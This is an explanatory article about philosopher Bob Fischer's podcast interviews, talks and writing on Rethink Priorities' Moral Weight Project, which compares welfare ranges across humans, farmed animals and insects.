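# Bob Fischer's interviews and talks on Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project

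## The project and where Fischer explained it

The Moral Weight Project was an attempt to put benefits to humans and benefits to farmed animals on one scale. Bob Fischer, a philosopher at Texas State University, led it for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and their funders. A donor can spend a dollar on bed nets that protect children from malaria or on a campaign to get laying hens out of cages. Charity evaluators have ways of comparing bed nets with clean drinking water, but Fischer said that people comparing bed nets with hen campaigns may "experience some vertigo" and have no idea how to proceed. The people who most wanted a way to make this comparison belonged to effective altruism, the movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good. Fischer made the remark to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast carried his fullest account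 of the work.

Fischer trained in epistemology and logic, took no ethics courses, and gave animals little thought until his mid-twenties, when he and his wife drove past a truckload of pigs on the way to slaughter and she began to tear up. He tells the story in an oral-history interview, Conservation History Association of Texas' *Bob Fischer* (2025). Once he started teaching, he found that animals were a good way into questions about who counts morally and how much, and he began researching the subject around 2011.

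The research for the project ran from May 2021 to October 2022, according to Fischer's *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*, published by Rethink Priorities. When he announced the project's book, he gave the end date as February 2023, presumably counting the months of writing up. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to effective altruism, provided part of the money. Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Moral Patienthood and Moral Weight Research* (2021) lists two grants totalling $315,500 over two years, which Open Philanthropy hoped would help it choose among farm animal projects and between animals and other causes. Rethink Priorities spent roughly $603,000 more on the public side of the work between 2021 and 2023, from individual donors and its own unrestricted funds, so Open Philanthropy covered about a third of the cost. Open Philanthropy later added $15,000 to make the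 book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, free to read.

The team studied 11 species: pigs, chickens, two fish (salmon and carp), three crustaceans (crabs, crayfish and shrimp), three insects (silkworms, honey bees and black soldier flies), and octopuses. It chose all but the octopuses because they are farmed in large numbers. People often ask Fischer why cattle aren't on the list, and he answers that farmers raise very few cattle by comparison. Hardly anyone farms octopuses yet, but companies want to, and the team thought it better to have an estimate before the industry grew.

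### Buckets, ranges and lifespans

Fischer uses "moral weight" to mean a rate for converting a unit of one species' welfare into a unit of another's. To explain where such a rate could come from, he asks listeners to picture individuals as buckets and welfare as water. A bucket's size is the individual's capacity for welfare, and some buckets may be large and others tiny. If you can compare their sizes, you have a first idea of how much is at stake for a hen or a human. Fischer warns that not everyone accepts this picture. The project also assumes that a given amount of welfare counts the same whoever has it, so an individual with a bigger bucket can have more welfare but isn't more important.

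Fischer gave 80,000 Hours several reasons someone might think that species differ in their capacity for welfare. Some experiences may be worse for a human than for a frog because of what the human can understand about them. Someone might also hope that differences in welfare explain why people think it acceptable to do things to animals that they would never do to each other. Or perhaps welfare depends on how life seems to the one living it, and some animals can't tell much about how well or badly their lives are going.

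Capacity for welfare has two parts:

capacity for welfare = welfare range × lifespan

The welfare range is the difference between how well and how badly things can go for an individual at one moment, and the project expresses it as a share of the human range. If an animal has half the human range and lives 10 years, compared with 80 for a human, it has half as much welfare at stake as a person in any given hour, but one sixteenth as much over a whole life. The project focused on the range and mostly set lifespan aside because donors usually compare benefits over a fixed period, such as a year out of a cage against a year of healthy human life.

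In practice, Fischer said, the team used "best" and "worst" in that definition to mean the ends of the typical range for an individual in good health and tolerable surroundings, because nobody can compare a person's experience on MDMA with a chicken's enjoyment of some corn. For humans, the top of the scale is the average welfare of an average person in full health.

On the podcast he gave a toy calculation in which leaving a battery cage makes a hen 40% better off and a hen's welfare range is a tenth of a human's. Each hen then gains 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 of a human unit, so a campaign that frees a thousand hens produces 40 units.

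The written version is more complicated because the human unit has to be one that charities already use. Many of them count disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, where averting one DALY means saving one year of healthy human life. If the human range is 100 points and the hen's is 10, running from −5 to +5, then moving a hen from a cage at −2.5 to an aviary at −1.25 is worth 1.25 points for as long as it lasts. In his introduction, Fischer divided that by 100 to get 0.0125 DALYs per hen per year, because the DALY system recognises no human state worse than death and so puts the whole human range above zero. In the later post that gave the results, Rethink Priorities let the human range run from −50 to +50, divided by 50, and got 0.025.

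All these inputs are invented for illustration, but the answer doubled only because zero moved on the human scale. The hen, the cage and the welfare range stayed the same. Anyone using a welfare range also has to judge how badly off a caged hen is, which the project left to later work.

### What donors did before

Fischer described two ways that donors were already dividing money between humans and animals. One was to avoid comparing the two. A funder who thinks bed nets and hen welfare are both important, but can't compare them, can give some money to each without deciding how much one is worth relative to the other. This approach is known as worldview diversification, and Fischer called it a reasonable response to a very hard problem.

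The other was to take a moral weight from any available source. Some people relied on their own sympathies. Fischer distrusts this because most people can remember a group of humans they cared nothing about until they met some of them. If sympathy depends that much on acquaintance, it is a poor guide to how much chickens matter. Surveys don't help either, because they can find the point at which people are indifferent between helping hens and saving a year of human life, but the donor wanted to know where people ought to be indifferent.

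Others have used neuron counts to compare the welfare of different species. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested this as a very rough heuristic in a draft of *What We Owe the Future*, and the blogger Scott Alexander used it to compare eating beef with eating chicken. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so by this method a unit of human welfare counts for 390 times as much as a unit of chicken welfare. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, the project's full report on the idea, Shriver compares raising the welfare of ten people by two points each with doing the same for five thousand chickens. The people gain 20 points, more than the chickens' 12.82 after the neuron discount. With the project's own central figure for chickens, about a third, the chickens' total would exceed 3,300.

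The choice therefore matters a lot, and Fischer took the case for neuron counts seriously. Economists have long used income as a proxy for human welfare. Its flaws are well known, but economists can fairly ask whether critics have a better measure with actual data. On a charitable reading, neuron counts are the same kind of proxy, imperfect but perhaps the best available. Budolfson and Spears, proponents whom Adam Shriver quotes in his report, had made a similar comparison between neuron counts and the use of consumption to estimate human well-being.

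Fischer's first objection was that large animals need more neurons just to run their senses and muscles, so part of any neuron count reflects body size. He thought the rest might track intelligence, if it tracks anything, but it isn't obvious why intelligence should matter morally. Among humans we mostly insist that it doesn't, and he called it pernicious to rank people's moral value that way. Intelligence might even reduce suffering, since a person in pain can tell herself that it will soon be over. Fischer also cited a suggestion by the biologist Richard Dawkins that simple animals, which learn and remember less, may need more intense pain to keep them out of danger.

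Fischer argued against the idea that more neurons mean more intense pain, regardless of intelligence. He said biologists don't think about brains this way, because neurons carry out functions and two animals might achieve the same function with very different numbers of them. Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, Shriver's summary of his report, cites one study that found a region of the cortex was thicker in people more sensitive to pain, but others that found more pain alongside less brain volume. Brain imaging hasn't produced a reliable marker of pain either, and the pattern of activity in the scans seems to matter much more than the number of active neurons. Bees have very small brains, yet they play and recognise objects across different senses.

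The human studies are limited evidence because they compare people with other people, and Shriver grants that differences within a species are small beside those between species. A 390-fold gap could matter even if small gaps don't. He also concedes that counting neurons would improve on many current methods. The argument makes it hard to justify using neuron counts alone, but it doesn't show that they are irrelevant or that the true ratio for chickens is anywhere near one. Shriver recommended including them as one measure among several. Fischer reached a similar conclusion on the podcast. It wasn't obvious to him that anyone could do better, but he thought somebody should at least try.

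### The four steps

His team started from a theory of welfare, because you have to say what makes a life go well before you can look for signs that life can go better for one animal than another. Someone who thinks welfare consists of satisfying desires would look for evidence of stronger desires. The team adopted hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter for welfare, so they looked for evidence of more intense pleasures and pains.

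There is no agreed measure of that intensity, so the second step was to find proxies, observable traits that might vary with it. To do this, the team asked what valenced states (experiences that feel good or bad) are for. One theory is that they represent information that matters for survival, such as that something is good and worth getting more of. Another is that they let an animal compare different kinds of options, and a third is that they help it learn. Each theory implies traits that researchers can look for.

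Fischer used numerical cognition to show how indirect the link to welfare can be. Counting has nothing to do with welfare as such, but if pain carries information, then evidence about how much information an animal can represent may be evidence about its pains. The link is easier to see with painkillers, since an animal that takes an analgesic when one is available seems to find its pain worth getting rid of. Reversal learning means dropping a response that used to earn a reward and switching to another. If pleasure and pain exist to guide learning and choice, an animal that can revise what it has learned may make more use of them.

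Inferring intensity from any of these traits requires a large leap. For instance, an animal might distinguish many levels of pain within a narrow range of intensity. Rethink Priorities admitted that it shared the doubts about some proxies, but it kept a trait if at least one reasonable theory connected it to welfare ranges. It had no independent way to check the final numbers, so it had no good grounds for removing traits.

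Third, the team searched the literature for evidence on over 90 traits in each of the 11 species, and specialists reviewed the evidence where possible. The team scored traits as present or absent, leaning one way or the other, and marked a trait unknown when they could find no relevant research. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Fischer for 80,000 Hours, noted a problem with this scoring. A bee and a human can both get a yes for some kind of learning, though the human version is far more sophisticated, so the scores could make the two look more alike than they are.

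Fischer agreed that the scores should change as knowledge improves, and said a survey of experts could already help. But the published studies mostly describe these traits in words and offer no scale, and he didn't trust himself to invent one. For every correction that pushed the estimates one way, he expected to find another that pushed them back. Intuitive adjustments would also tend to introduce a bias towards humans, which was the team's worry about scoring something like parental care by degrees. Rodriguez's point is still a good one, because yes-or-no scoring errs in a predictable direction. The team's choice to count missing data against the animals pushes the other way, but nobody knows how far the two offset each other.

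The last step was to turn a list of traits into a number. There is no settled way to do this. An animal with half the traits on the list might have half the human range, or a hundredth of it. The team therefore built several models, each based on a different view of how traits relate to range. It left the Equality Model out of the final estimates because that model could be accused of biasing the results in favour of animals, a quantitative model because too much data was missing, and two others because they needed assumptions beyond those the project had already made. With the remaining models, the team ran Monte Carlo simulations, which draw random values repeatedly to produce a spread of possible results.

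The team then made two adjustments. The first accounted for the possibility that some animals may fit more experience into a second than humans do. A rough sign of this is how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady to them. Jason Schukraft, who had studied the question for Rethink Priorities, put the chance that species differ in this way to a morally relevant degree at about 70%, and the chance that flicker roughly tracks the difference at about 40%, so the team discounted the adjustment accordingly. It then adjusted each estimate for the probability of sentience, meaning the chance that the animal has any valenced states at all.

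### The talks and interviews

Fischer began presenting the project publicly in early 2023. On 7 February he gave an online talk hosted by New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, which studies the minds and moral status of nonhumans. According to the programme's announcement, *Why interspecies welfare comparisons are both important and difficult to make* (2023), he would argue against neuron counts, offer a better framework, and discuss its implications for several farmed species. The same month he was a guest on the podcast *On What Matters*. He also spoke to effective altruists at two EA Global conferences that year, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in Boston. He was joined in Boston by Laura Duffy, the Rethink Priorities researcher whose report tested how well work on chickens holds up if they matter much less than the project suggests.

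The 80,000 Hours episode came out on 8 March 2024 and runs 141 minutes. It covers the method, the results for each species, and the main objections, for listeners deciding where to put their money or their careers. *How I Learned to Love Shrimp*, a podcast for animal advocates, interviewed Fischer about whether insects feel pain, how fast the insect industry is growing, and what advocates might do about it. Its hosts referred listeners to 80,000 Hours for the moral weights. He has also appeared on *Moral Mayhem* and, in January 2025, in the philosophy blog *Bentham's Newsletter*.

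Some other interviews barely touch on the project. Our Hen House's *Transcript for Episode 701, Interview with Bob Fischer* records a conversation with animal advocates about ethics in general. The host, Mariann Sullivan, worried that talk of insect suffering gives people an excuse to ignore cows, and Fischer saw her point. He said he can weep over chickens, but his sympathy starts to give out with some of these smaller creatures, and then he notices that other people say the same about all animals. The San Marcos Record's *Bob Fischer discusses ethics of insect sentience with Big Ideas TXST podcast* covers his appearance on his university's own podcast. His oral-history interview with the Conservation History Association of Texas, recorded on 14 January 2025, covered factory farming and the alligator, which Texans may be keeping alive in the wild by farming it for its skin.

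## What he told listeners the numbers mean

When Luisa Rodriguez asked for results by species, Fischer said that pigs have about half the human welfare range, chickens a third, octopuses a fifth, bees 7%, and salmon 5% or 6%. These rounded figures match the medians that Rethink Priorities had already published, along with a 5th and a 95th percentile for each animal.

| Species | What Fischer said | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
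|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | about half | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | about a third | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopuses | about a fifth | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Bees | about 7% | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 5% or 6% | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |

Fischer described vivid behavior for most of these animals. A hen will work very hard to reach a nest box before she lays. Pigs behave a lot like dogs, and octopuses squirt water at lab staff they dislike, even after the staff change clothes. Some farmed salmon, which farmers call "loser fish", become so stressed that they float to the surface and seem to give up. Such stories make it easier to believe that an animal has some kind of mental life, but they don't show whether its welfare range is a half or a fifth of ours. Fischer admitted that the traits behind the estimates are duller. For the octopus, one of them is learning to avoid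 a place it associates with pain.

The octopus figure also counts each octopus as one mind. Some people have wondered whether an octopus has nine, because its arms contain so many neurons and sometimes seem to explore on their own. Having nine would change its moral weight a great deal. The team wrote a separate report on the idea and decided against it, because an animal presumably evolved to act as one coordinated system and the evidence for several minds is weak.

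Fischer told listeners that a chicken's pleasures and pains are maybe a third as intense as ours. This leaves out that the published figures, including the 0.332 for chickens, are reduced to account for the chance that the animal feels nothing. If chickens had an 80% chance of being sentient, for example, a sentient chicken's range of pleasure and pain would be about 42% as wide as a human's, since 0.332 is 80% of 0.415.

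The discount for doubts about sentience is modest for chickens, because Fischer thinks they very probably matter, and larger for animals whose sentience the team doubts more. A commenter on the results post noticed that the team had initially given salmon and carp the same probability of sentience as crabs, 43% on average. If salmon stayed near that level, their 0.056 would become 0.13 if we assumed they were sentient. The numbers in the table already include this discount, so applying it again counts the same doubt twice.

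### Orders of magnitude

Fischer wanted people to remember that the vertebrates' welfare ranges are probably within a factor of ten of humans', and that the invertebrates' are within a factor of 100 of those vertebrates', rather than a specific figure like 0.3 for chickens. His practical advice for bees was "don't zero them out". Rodriguez summed this up as one human hour against 10 or 100 animal hours. Fischer corrected her, saying it could be as much as 1,000, because an invertebrate could have a hundredth of the range of a vertebrate that itself has a tenth of ours.

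This message differs from the table, which puts carp (0.089) and salmon at less than a tenth of the human figure. Rethink Priorities also thinks that none of the four vertebrates has more than double the welfare range of any other, yet its median for pigs is nine times its median for salmon. These differences arise partly because the broader claims assume that the animals are sentient and the table doesn't. The rest comes from the team's judgement, as it suspects that the fish score low mainly because there is little research on them.

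The team gave the claim about humans and vertebrates a confidence of 0.65, the one about invertebrates 0.6, and the one about doubling 0.7. So the team allows about a one in three chance that the vertebrates are not within a factor of ten of us, even if hedonism is true and the animals are sentient. In a forum comment, Fischer called the specific values "just placeholders" and said that the models inform the team's views without directly determining them. Listeners who accept the order-of-magnitude message are trusting the researchers' judgement as well as their models.

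### Three chickens and fourteen bees

Fischer told 80,000 Hours that "we're not saying one human equals three chickens". Rodriguez then rephrased the comparison, saying that sparing three chickens an hour of suffering matters about as much as sparing one person an hour of it. Fischer didn't object, but he said he wasn't totally comfortable with it either, and asked whether she would really have felt much better if the number had been 300.

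The two statements are compatible because he was talking about individuals and she was talking about hours. Humans live much longer than chickens, so more is at stake in a whole human life. A forum reader asked whether the takeaway was that a human is worth around 50 chickens, presumably after allowing for lifespan. Fischer answered that this was right if the reader measured a person's value purely by the welfare that person can generate, took welfare to be the intensity of pleasures and pains, added these up symmetrically, and ignored indirect effects. So he rejects the figure of three but doesn't rule out other exchange rates between individuals, and he wants the assumptions stated alongside them.

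Even by the hour, the three-to-one ratio holds only if the chicken and the person are equally far along their own scales. If the human range is −50 to 50 and the chicken's is −16.6 to 16.6, a person halfway to the bottom is at −25 and a chicken halfway down is at −8.3, so three such chickens roughly balance one such person. But a person with a mild headache might be at −2, and even one of those chickens would be worse off. Rodriguez later spoke of "similarly painful experiences", which obscures this condition. If the two pains were equally bad, an hour of the chicken's pain would count as much as an hour of the person's, because the project counts equal welfare equally.

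Rodriguez divided 1 by the 7% figure for bees, got 14, and imagined a human on one railway track and 14 bees on the other. A train would kill them, so the example compares lives, but it ignores how long those lives last, as she said herself. If a bee lived for six months and the person for 80 years, 14 would become about 2,250. Fischer didn't make this correction. He said that people discount bees for being small and would feel differently about a bee the size of a rhino, and that any theory which adds up welfare will favour the bees if there are enough of them. Both points may be right, but neither corrects the 14, and a listener could easily have accepted it.

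Fischer was stricter in writing. He complained on the forum that people were using the estimates to make claims like "100 humans = ~33 chickens". The equation is backwards, since it makes a chicken worth about three humans, and he presumably meant that 100 chickens equal about 33 humans. He was objecting to multiplying the number of animals by the estimate, and said people should at least adjust for lifespan and average welfare levels. The welfare adjustment is easy to forget because a welfare range doesn't measure how well off the animal actually is.

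Fischer also discouraged anyone from relying on the third significant figure, and he preferred medians to means because extreme values can shift a mean substantially. Using medians is a problem for donors who maximise expected value, because expected value is a mean, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The mean can be far from the median. For shrimp, the median is 0.031 and the 95th percentile is 1.149. One simulated value in twenty is therefore at least 1.149, and those values alone put the mean above 0.057, nearly twice the median.

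When Rodriguez asked how to apply the chicken figure, Fischer suggested that donors use it to check how they already divide their giving. Someone who gives 90% to humans and 10% to animals could do the calculation, find that helping chickens looks very cheap, and move to 60/40. He didn't expect most people to be comfortable giving everything to animals.

### Forty per cent of what?

In Fischer's toy calculation, taking a thousand hens out of cages made each hen 40% better off, which came to 40 human units. A listener commenting on the episode objected that this doesn't follow. The listener supposed that hens' welfare ranges from −10 to 10 and humans' from −100 to 100. If leaving the cage halves a hen's suffering, she might go from −10 to −5 or from −6 to −3, and there is no way to know which from the example. The listener also asked where a year of human life belongs on the human scale, and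 whether a person saved by a charity should count as being at 100 throughout.

Another commenter suspected that Fischer meant 40 percentage points of a hen's whole range, which is 20 points wide, so each hen would gain 8 points. If Fischer instead meant 40 percentage points of the negative half, which is 10 points wide, each hen would gain only 4. The thousand hens would gain 8,000 points in total on the first reading and 4,000 on the second.

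The human unit is ambiguous in the same way. If one unit is the whole human range, 200 points, the campaign produces either 40 units or 20. If one unit is a year in full health, 100 points above zero, it produces 80 or 40. Fischer's answer of 40 is right as long as he measures hens and humans the same way, using either the whole range for both or half the range for both. The written example from Rethink Priorities uses halves. Someone who takes "40% better off" to mean 40% less suffering calculates a smaller gain, since a hen at −6 would gain 2.4 points. The hen's welfare range is one tenth of the human range in every version, so estimating it more precisely wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

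### What the caveats do to the figures

Scoring traits as yes or no might hide large differences in degree. Rethink Priorities gave the example of discovering that reversal learning has ten levels and that shrimp reach only the second. The team also doesn't know how much each trait should count, so the results could change significantly if having a self-concept turned out to be ten times as important as parental care.

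A related complaint was that the literature review found suspiciously few traits that animals lack. According to the post, readers might reasonably cut the estimates by 25% to 50% for this reason, but a 90% cut would be unreasonable. Halving the chicken figure leaves 0.166, still within a factor of ten of humans. Cutting it by 90% leaves 0.033, so the claim of being within a factor of ten would no longer hold for chickens either.

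Better research might not lower the estimates overall, though. Fischer told another commenter that the large gaps between humans and many invertebrates come partly from using so many proxies and focusing on cognitive ones. He expected the gaps to shrink if the proxies were more closely tied to pleasure and pain themselves.

Missing data counts against an animal in these estimates, so the less a species has been studied, the lower it scores. Fischer used this to explain why salmon came out below bees. He told listeners that some researchers are fascinated by bees, while few people care about the inner lives of the fish they eat, so the difference was "just ignorance doing the work". In a comment under the results, he said the team doesn't actually believe that bees rank above salmon. The two intervals overlap almost completely, and salmon have the higher 95th percentile. Starting fish with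 the same probability of sentience as crabs may also have contributed to the ranking. Rethink Priorities kept the order because it couldn't find a non-arbitrary correction, but by the time of the podcast the team was working on ways to control for how well studied a species is.

The strangest numbers are the 95th percentiles for octopuses, pigs and shrimp, which are above the human level. One reason is the suggestion, which Fischer credited to Richard Dawkins, that simpler animals may need stronger pain signals. In the comments on the results, a reply following up on Fischer's explained that the pig's 95th percentile of 1.031 comes from a model in which animals feel more because they can't rationalise their feelings, like a pet that gets anxious when its owner packs for a trip. The pig's 5th percentile of 0.005 comes from the neuron-count model, and it rises to 0.20 when that model is left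 out.

So these wide intervals mostly reflect disagreement between theories, not measurements showing that some pigs feel 200 times as much as others. The estimates for different species may also rise and fall together, since a theory that gives a low estimate for pigs will probably give a low estimate for chickens too. Another commenter worked out that if you treat the two estimates as independent, you will understate your uncertainty about the total harm of eating both animals and overstate it when you compare one with the other.

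The upper bounds also reflect the adjustment for faster subjective time. Fischer illustrated this with a spinning fan rather than a flickering light. The blades blur together for us but not for an animal that sees faster. An animal that suffered half as intensely as we do but experienced twice as much subjective time would suffer as much per hour as we do.

He also mentioned people who say that time slowed down during a car crash. Rodriguez, who had been in one, remembered having extra time to think, but she still remembered the crash as lasting a few seconds. Fischer replied that people might have more experience in the moment and still remember it as short. That's possible, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to test by asking people. Fischer called the idea highly controversial and said that the philosopher Andreas Mogensen is very sceptical of this reading of the evidence. The adjustment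 mainly stretches the ends of the distributions, so someone who rejects it can keep roughly the same medians.

### Insects

Fischer began the project already convinced that chickens and pigs matter a lot, but he was inclined to see insects as "little robots", as he put it on the forum. He was comfortable with a 1% baseline probability that an invertebrate is sentient. By the end he thought the range should be something like 10% to 50%, and slightly higher in some cases. If nothing else changes, that makes an insect's expected importance 10 to 50 times greater. He added that his intuitions probably hadn't shifted much, but that he puts less weight on them here than his critic did.

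The research on fruit flies struck Fischer most. He told 80,000 Hours that videos of bees playing with balls are adorable, but that he found it more compelling to read scientists praising fruit flies as models of human depression. The researchers starve the flies and deprive them of sleep, and the flies get depressed. In 80,000 Hours' *Meghan Barrett on upending everything you thought you knew about bugs*, an insect neurobiologist discussed work in which human antidepressants successfully treated such states. Fischer also discussed the fruit flies for an audience of animal advocates in Our Hen House's *Insect Sentience with Bob Fischer* (2025).

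Fischer (2025) set out the case at length the same month in *The Case for Insect Consciousness*, which describes a Korean experiment with capsaicin, the chemical that makes peppers hot. Fruit flies normally can't feel its burn, so the researchers engineered some with the human receptor for it. The engineered larvae curled up and thrashed when the researchers brushed capsaicin on them. Engineered adults that had gone 18 hours without food took a sip of liquid laced with capsaicin, ran away and rubbed at their mouthparts. They starved to death rather than drink more.

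The thrashing could be a reflex, like pulling your hand off a hot stove before you feel anything. Starving beside food is harder to explain as a reflex. Fischer adds that drugs that relieve human pain also change how insects respond, and that a fly that has lost a leg tries to escape at 38°C instead of the usual 42°C. He then argues that either fruit flies are a bad model of pain and lots of researchers are wasting their time, or they are a good one, which is a reason to think they feel pain. A third possibility is that flies share enough of our nerve chemistry to be useful for screening painkillers without feeling anything.

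Fischer's broader claim is easier to defend. He thinks insects should get the benefit of the doubt because no theory of consciousness is accepted widely enough to rule out that they are conscious, though he worries that he gives it too readily.

Fischer asks for very little in the essay. He doesn't oppose pesticides or experiments on fruit flies, and he says insects can deserve better treatment without dominating our moral thinking. This applies to policy the podcast's advice not to give insects zero weight. He has also tried to fill the gaps in the research. In *Help Fund Insect Welfare Science*, Fischer, Waldhorn and abrahamrowe (2024) launched the Arthropoda Foundation to pay for studies of what is good or bad for insects. In *To a first approximation, all farmed animals are bugs*, Fischer (2025) reported that the foundation had given about $160,000 to seven studies that year, on behalf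 of at least a trillion farmed animals. Arthropoda hoped to spend at least $205,000 in 2026. In March 2026, Fischer posted a database of near-term interventions for wild animals.

He has changed how he makes the case, however. In some of his talks he had argued that insects might count, that there are a lot of them, and that we can make their lives better. In *Caring about Bugs Isn't Weird*, Fischer (2025) stands by those points but regrets implying that concern for insects is a "wild gambit" that depends on sheer numbers. He had spoken with hundreds of entomologists, and most thought it reasonable to care about insect welfare. He admits that they were a self-selected group. They still kill insects for their work, but they would rather kill fewer and do it less painfully.

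Fischer suggested, somewhat arbitrarily, that at most 10% of the money spent on animals should go to invertebrates in the near term. That would be $25 million to $30 million, more than he thought organisations in the field were ready to use. He warned that it is easy to do harm when so little is known about how to help. In the comments, he said he was sceptical of the expected-value models common on the forum, because people build them hastily and the outputs are highly sensitive to speculative inputs. An insect's welfare range is one such input. He wrote that theoretical debates of this kind should have only a small influence on people's thinking.

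## Which assumptions he says drive the conclusions

Fischer's main reply to people who find these results absurd is that their discomfort comes more from trading human welfare against animal welfare at all than from the particular ratio. He asked Luisa Rodriguez whether she would have felt much better about 300 chickens than about three. At 300 to 1, someone still has to let a person suffer for the sake of chickens, and he suspected most people would dislike that almost as much. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he traced the discomfort to commitments his listeners already had. They want to do the most good and think this means comparing benefits across species, so they need some rate of exchange.

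These commitments come from utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about the greatest total welfare and count everyone's welfare equally. Fischer told Rodriguez that if you dislike its implication that enough bees outweigh a human, "that's not my fault". At EA Global Bay Area in 2023, he said, "If you didn't want animals to dominate, maybe you shouldn't have been a utilitarian". Ariel Simnegar later quoted that line in an essay urging Open Philanthropy to spend more on animals.

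Fischer is right that a utilitarian can't avoid some trade-off between humans and animals, since smaller welfare ranges only raise the number of animals needed to outweigh a human. When a critic on the forum objected to the bee estimate, Fischer doubted that the critic would be much happier if ten beehives outweighed one human.

The size of the ratio still matters to a donor choosing between helping chickens and helping people. *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings*, an October 2024 post that rebuilt Rethink Priorities' calculations, put the benefit of spending $1,000 on getting hens out of cages at about 6,000 chicken DALYs, before any conversion to the human scale. The same money averts about 20 human DALYs through the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets. If three chicken DALYs are worth one human DALY, the hen campaign does about 100 times as much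 good as the nets. At 300 to 1, Fischer's own example, 6,000 chicken DALYs are worth 20 human ones, so the two do equal good.

Campaigns for chickens raised for meat come out about ten times better than bed nets with the project's weights, but about ten times worse with neuron counts. So someone who hears 300 instead of 3 might feel no better about the trade-off but still have good reason to give the money to people.

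Fischer also warned listeners not to infer how much someone matters from whom they would save. He said he might let almost any number of strangers die to save his own children, but he doesn't conclude that his children have infinite worth and everyone else a tiny fraction of it. Rodriguez pictured a human who might have a job and a family and whom she could hug, and found it nearly impossible to imagine letting a trolley hit that person to save any number of chickens. By Fischer's reasoning, her reluctance is weak evidence about how much a chicken can suffer.

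The example also suggests that people who dislike his conclusions can accept the welfare ranges but reject the rule that we should always do what produces the most welfare. Fischer made this point on the forum. If he saved humans over beehives, he said, it might be because he doesn't think small harms always add up to outweigh large ones, because he gives some weight to partiality, or because death is much worse for humans than for bees.

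He is less patient with people who reject the welfare ranges themselves on a hunch. In another comment, Fischer argued that such hunches are probably about how much we care about animals, that nobody has calibrated them, and that they are biased. Anyone who relies on them has no answer to a person who uses the same method to put a very low value on other humans. But the complaint about calibration also applies to the project's estimates, since the team had no independent check on them.

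Fischer himself had expected larger gaps between humans and animals. He said he could have reworked the method to produce them, but the approach that seemed most natural didn't. He had also expected effective altruists to agree more about philosophy than they do. He now thinks many of them aren't all that utilitarian and use the language of utilitarianism because it is convenient for cost-effectiveness analysis. But most of the critics he had come across were sympathetic to both utilitarianism and hedonism, which makes his conclusions harder for them to reject.

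### Hedonism

Hedonism excludes much of what people mean when they say that human lives are richer. Rodriguez was partly inclined to think that what matters is falling in love, or having friendships that last 50 years. For a hedonist, these things matter only because of how good or bad they feel. If your favourite team loses, that is bad for you only to the extent that it makes you sad. Fischer thinks people often confuse having more kinds of feeling with having stronger ones. Humans probably have more ways of being unhappy than chickens do, but under hedonism a welfare range depends only on intensity.

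Fischer begins his case for hedonism by asking, as a child might, why you want a job, a friendship, or a political victory. Each answer invites another "why?" until you reach the answer that it makes people feel good, where the questions seem to stop. Fischer thinks "What's wrong with you?" is the right response to someone who then asks why you care about preventing pain.

Fischer has doubts about hedonism, though. He said some things seem worth knowing even if they make your life worse and you can't do anything about them, which may be why people read the news. He also brought up the experience machine, an imaginary device that simulates any experiences you want while you accomplish none of what you think you are accomplishing. If you would refuse to plug in, you seem to care about more than how your life feels. Fischer said hedonism gives the right results when we value ourselves as animals,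 but that as agents we value knowledge and real achievement. Part of him suspects that this is just intellectualising, and that we too are chasing pleasures and avoiding pains.

A hedonist can explain away some of these intuitions. Chasing pleasure directly is a poor way to get it, as with someone who lives for cocaine, so people may do better by valuing other things. Fischer also accepts that he would probably have more welfare if he spent less time on philosophy and more playing pool in a bar. He thinks a good theory should allow what is best for him to differ from what is best for everyone else. He was less sure how all pleasant experiences could fit on one scale. This is a serious problem for the project, which needs such a scale to compare species.

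### Tortured Tim

Fischer says the estimates could still be useful if hedonism is false, as long as pleasure and pain make up a large part of welfare. 80,000 Hours chose his explanation of this as the clip from his episode for *2024 highlightapalooza* (2024), a compilation of the podcast's best moments that year. He supports the claim with a thought experiment he calls Tortured Tim.

Tim's life is going as well as it can in every way that doesn't depend on how he feels. He has lots of friends, many achievements and important knowledge. But someone is torturing him, and he is in as much pain as he can be. If you think Tim isn't well off on balance at that moment, you must also think that all those goods together can't outweigh the worst pain.

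Let N be the most that non-hedonic goods can add to Tim's welfare and H the most that pain can take away. His welfare is N − H, so if it is below zero, N is smaller than H. To get from there to a welfare range, we need to assume that pleasure can be as good as pain is bad, and that things like failure and ignorance can be as bad as achievement and knowledge are good. The full human range is then 2H + 2N, and pleasure and pain account for more than half of it. If a chicken's range of pleasure and pain is a third of ours and it has no non-hedonic goods, its welfare range is more than a sixth of the full human range. Without these symmetry assumptions, the figure could be lower.

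Rethink Priorities' *Theories of welfare and welfare range estimates* gives a looser bound, and argues that choosing a different theory of welfare would probably change the estimated differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten.

Not everyone accepts the verdict on Tim. Rodriguez wondered about people who would rather go on living under torture because they value life, or their family's existence, so much. She allowed that she might not be imagining enough pain. Such people might also be hoping for better days afterwards, which doesn't affect how well they are doing now. When Fischer presented the case at a university, a man in the audience said Tim's life was obviously worth living and was in fact "one of the better lives". Fischer responded with an incredulous stare, which he now feels guilty about.

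Fischer also mentioned the possibility that nobody can really have these goods while being tortured, though he didn't find this very plausible. If it's true, Tim would be badly off partly because he had lost the goods, so his case couldn't show how little they are worth.

Fischer then fell back on a more modest claim, which sets only a weak bound, that people should not say non-hedonic goods are 100 times as important as pleasure and pain. If these goods were 100 times as important and chickens had none of them, a chicken's welfare range would fall from a third of ours to about a three-hundredth, roughly the point at which hen campaigns and bed nets are equally cost-effective. If they were ten times as important, the chicken would still have about 3% of the human range.

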